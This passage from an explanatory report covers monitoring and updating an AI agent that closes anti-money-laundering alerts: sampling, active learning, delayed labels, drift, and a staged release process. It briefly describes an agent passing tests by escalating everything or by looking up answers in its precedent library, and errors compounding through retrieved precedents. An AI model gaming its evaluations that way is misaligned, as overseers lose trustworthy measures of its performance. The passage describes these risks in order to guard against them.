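Large weights also magnify wrong labels. After weighting, the six or so false objections that reviewers might raise in a sample of 300 count as 140 suspicious alerts. The bank has to resolve those objections before it trains on them. It could also cap the weights at, say, 10 so that one label can't dominate. But the 0.6 misses in an average sample would then count as 6 instead of 14, and the model would again underestimate the risk in closed alerts. Sampling riskier closures more heavily, as in the earlier stratified example, keeps the weights small where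 misses are most common.

Over a year, the random samples would include about 514 of the invoice closures, including about four misses. A model may learn little from four examples, but a person who reads them side by side might notice the typed invoice numbers, and the bank could then investigate many more closures of that kind.

### Letting the model choose what people label

Active learning automatically selects the cases whose labels would improve the model most. People label those cases, and the model is trained again. Uncertainty sampling, a common version, selects the cases with scores closest to 50%.

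*Machine learning methods to detect money laundering in the Bitcoin blockchain* (Lorenz, Silva and colleagues, 2020) reports a test on Bitcoin transactions that the company Elliptic had classified as licit or illicit. The researchers hid the labels of 29,894 transactions, then revealed 50 at a time. They selected the first batches at random or by searching for unusual transactions, until they had revealed at least one illicit transaction. After that, they could use the model to select which labels to reveal next.

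With all the labels, the best model reached an F1 of 0.83 on later transactions. With 1,500 labels, about 5% of the total, uncertainty sampling, a form of active learning, reached 0.82. Choosing all 1,500 at random gave 0.78. Active learning added little because about a tenth of the transactions were illicit, so random batches soon contained enough of them. When Lorenz and colleagues removed illicit transactions to lower their share to 2% and then 0.5%, the advantage of active learning grew.

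A bank should expect less than these figures suggest. The experiment used stored labels in place of analysts. These labels arrived instantly, and the researchers treated them as correct. At the invented bank, 0.2% of closures are misses, so investigating random batches of closures would take about 500 investigations on average to find the first miss.

Uncertainty sampling also tends to miss the mistakes that concern a bank most. If the agent scores the invoice alerts at 0.2%, the method would skip them and choose alerts scored near 50%, which people probably see anyway. Looking for unusual closures may not help either. Lorenz and colleagues tried seven outlier-detection methods, and none had an F1 above 0.19 at the alert rates they report, because the illicit transactions were hidden among ordinary ones. A bank can spend part of its labelling budget on active learning, but it still needs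 the random sample to find confident mistakes and estimate how many there are.

There is little evidence from banks. Lorenz and colleagues cite an earlier study that needed 22% of the labels, but it covered only 92 accounts. Napier, a compliance-software vendor, worked with the university Politecnico di Milano on an active-learning system called Amaretto. Napier reports that the system raised the true-positive rate by up to 50% and cut compliance costs by 20% in the most realistic scenario tested, but it has an interest in the result. NSDPI's *Efficient detection of illicit financial activity* (2025), from a national-security institute at the University of Virginia, applied active learning to cryptocurrency transactions but describes the work as early-stage.

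### Late answers and drift

Researchers on card fraud have studied delayed labels for longer, because cardholders eventually report many of the frauds that banks miss. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) found that in a working system, only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, though a large majority were blocked within a week to ten days. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that some labels never arrive because not every customer checks their statements.

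One solution, described in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), is to train two models and take a weighted average of their scores. A "feedback" model learns from recent alerts that investigators have checked, and a "delayed" model learns from older transactions whose labels have had time to arrive. The feedback model adapts faster to new frauds but is trained only on suspicious transactions, while the delayed model is also trained on ordinary ones. A bank could use the same method for fraud alerts. Money laundering has no equivalent of a cardholder's complaint to supply the later labels, so for laundering alerts the delayed model would have to learn from second reviews and SARs.

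While a bank waits for labels, criminals' methods and customers' habits may change, a problem known as drift. The simplest check is to compare incoming data with older data. The Dutch white paper recommends the Population Stability Index, which divides the data into groups and adds up, over all groups,

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

The index is about 0.05 if the share of alerts above $10,000 rises from 20% to 30%, and zero if the share doesn't change. The Dutch Banking Association treats a high value as a reason to investigate, not proof of a fault.

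A low value doesn't prove that the model is working well either. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the wait for labels a "blind period" and warns against substituting changes in the data for measured performance. Some changes are harmless, and fraudsters can change their methods while keeping their transactions statistically ordinary. If launderers learn that including an invoice number gets alerts closed, the totals may barely change.

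Precision is easy to measure, because investigators review every alert the agent sends them, but it can also mislead, because it depends on how many alerts are suspicious. Suppose the number of suspicious alerts at the invented bank falls from 200 a month to 100 and the agent works as before. It now sends people 93 suspicious alerts and about 2,843 innocent ones, and precision drops from 6.2% to 3.2%. A manager who sees that drop might order a retraining the agent doesn't need.

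In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) therefore monitor recall and specificity (the share of innocent cases the model classifies as innocent). In the example, these stay at 93% and about 71%. They also propose an interim estimate for cases without labels, in which 100 alerts that each have a calibrated 5% probability of being suspicious count as five suspicious alerts and 95 innocent ones. On real data, this estimate recovered the true recall in some settings, but it only partly corrected precision, specificity and F1.

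The estimate is accurate only if the agent's scores are well calibrated. If the agent scores a new laundering method at 0.2%, the interim figure will count nearly all those alerts as innocent when the bank most needs a warning. Prati and de Faria also recommend reporting no value for a category that has no verified cases, so a bank that has found no suspicious trade-payment alerts this quarter would leave recall for that type blank.

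### How an agent changes without retraining

A bank can change a language-model agent in an afternoon without retraining the underlying model, whereas changing a conventional model requires retraining. The bank can edit the agent's written instructions, add a rule in ordinary software, connect a new tool or database, or let the agent retrieve past cases. A bank that requires tests only after retraining would not test these changes.

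Elastic, a software company, describes such a system in its own computer-security team. When an alert arrives, software collects the investigation guide for the detection rule that raised it, information about the employee concerned, and the cases analysts closed over the past 30 days after alerts from the same rule. One AI agent looks for patterns in those cases, another investigates the new alert, and a third writes the summary. Analysts can mark the AI's verdict as incorrect and explain why, and the agents read the explanation when a similar alert arrives.

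Elastic reports that the share of correct verdicts rose from 60% to 92% without a change of model. That figure measures agreement with the reasons analysts gave for closing cases, so it has the same weakness as a back-test against analysts' decisions. Elastic added the guides, the employee information and the past cases at the same time and doesn't report how much each contributed.

The pattern-finding agent is instructed that the analyst's chosen result "should be seen as the truth". Elastic has since added a button that lets an analyst accept the AI's verdict, after which the software fills in the closure notes and closes the case. If those notes repeat the AI's reasoning, the agent could later treat that reasoning as an analyst's finding, though Elastic doesn't report that this has happened.

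A bank that copied the design could repeat one wrong closure across many alerts. Suppose an investigator wrongly closes an alert on a caterer with the note "seasonal trade, supplier paid". Two weeks later, the agent investigates a similar alert on a baker, retrieves the caterer's case and proposes closure. The investigator glances at the precedent and agrees. The next alert has two precedents, and the sixth has five. All five depend on the same mistaken reading of a payment, though they look like independent judgements. A 30-day limit wouldn't stop the chain, because each closure adds a recent precedent.

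Nearly all of a bank's precedents are closures, which makes this worse. Elastic gives the example of a rule with 48 false positives in 50 alerts and calls that history critical context. The history is useful as a starting probability, but an agent that follows the majority will also close the two alerts that weren't false positives.

Removing a bad precedent from the cases an agent can retrieve takes effect at once, whereas developers can't easily remove one wrong label's influence from a trained model. At the invented bank, the agent may retrieve only cases that a second reviewer has confirmed or that a person decided before seeing the agent's proposal. It must also retrieve the most similar cases that ended in a report, if there are any. Each evidence record lists the precedents the agent used. When the bank finds that a precedent was wrong, it withdraws the case and reopens every closure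 that relied on it.

### From an override to a new version

To turn an override such as the florist's into a change to the agent, the invented bank takes these steps:

1. Adjudicate the overrides. In an earlier example, investigators overrode about 144 proposed closures a month, but only about four of those overrides corrected a real mistake. Training on the raw overrides would teach the agent to escalate innocent alerts. The bank uses the outcome of the Level 2 investigation instead, and a senior investigator settles any case that remains disputed.

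2. Find the cause. Developers rerun the agent on the saved evidence and change one thing at a time. If it escalates the florist's alert once it can see who owns Larkmere, the missing database mattered. If it still treats the typed invoice number as proof of a purchase, the instructions or a precedent may be at fault.

3. Choose the smallest fix that deals with the cause. For the florist's alert, the bank makes only the two changes that the reason codes suggested, to the agent's data access and to its instructions. A blunter rule that sent all 1,000 invoice alerts to people would take about 83 hours a month to find at most eight misses. Retraining comes later, if these changes fail. The Dutch Banking Association similarly keeps redevelopment for faults that retraining can't correct or for new requirements.

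4. Test the new version on alerts that its developers haven't used. The test set includes old failures, so that a new fix doesn't bring back an old mistake, and a random selection of ordinary alerts, so that the agent can't pass by escalating everything. All alerts on one customer belong on the same side of the split between development and testing, as the Dutch white paper advises. The bank also removes the test cases from the library of precedents, because the agent could otherwise look up the answers. It runs each case several times, since an agent may decide differently on a second attempt.

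5. Run the new version beside the current one on live alerts, without letting it decide anything. People investigate the alerts on which the two disagree. If there are 200 in a month, that takes about 17 hours. Suppose the new version escalates five reportable alerts that the current one would close, but closes two that the current one would escalate. The Dutch Banking Association calls a "no SAR left behind" standard unrealistic and asks for a net improvement, which this is. It speaks for banks, which would find the stricter standard expensive, but it is right that the existing system misses cases too. The invented bank reports all seven and checks whether the two new misses share a cause.

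6. Get approval from someone who didn't build the change. The head of compliance sees the test results, the known failures and the criteria that the bank set before the tests began. The Dutch Banking Association doesn't consider a parallel run necessary by default, provided that the bank has other sufficient evidence and everyone agrees on the criteria in advance. For an agent that closes alerts alone, 17 hours of checking seems a small price.

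7. Release the new version to a random tenth of one alert type. Because chance decides which version gets each alert, a large difference in their results probably comes from the change and not from the mix of customers.

8. Monitor closures, failed searches and overrides daily, and take a separate random sample of the new version's closures. The daily figures can reveal a broken tool within hours, but wrongly closed alerts appear only when people investigate the sample. The bank extends the release after the sample meets its limit for misses.

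9. Roll back if the results breach a limit set in advance. The bank needs a complete copy of the previous version, including its instructions, rules, tool settings and library of precedents. If a vendor has withdrawn the old model, people have to take over the alerts. The bank also deletes any precedents that the faulty version created, because the restored agent would otherwise retrieve them and repeat the same mistakes.
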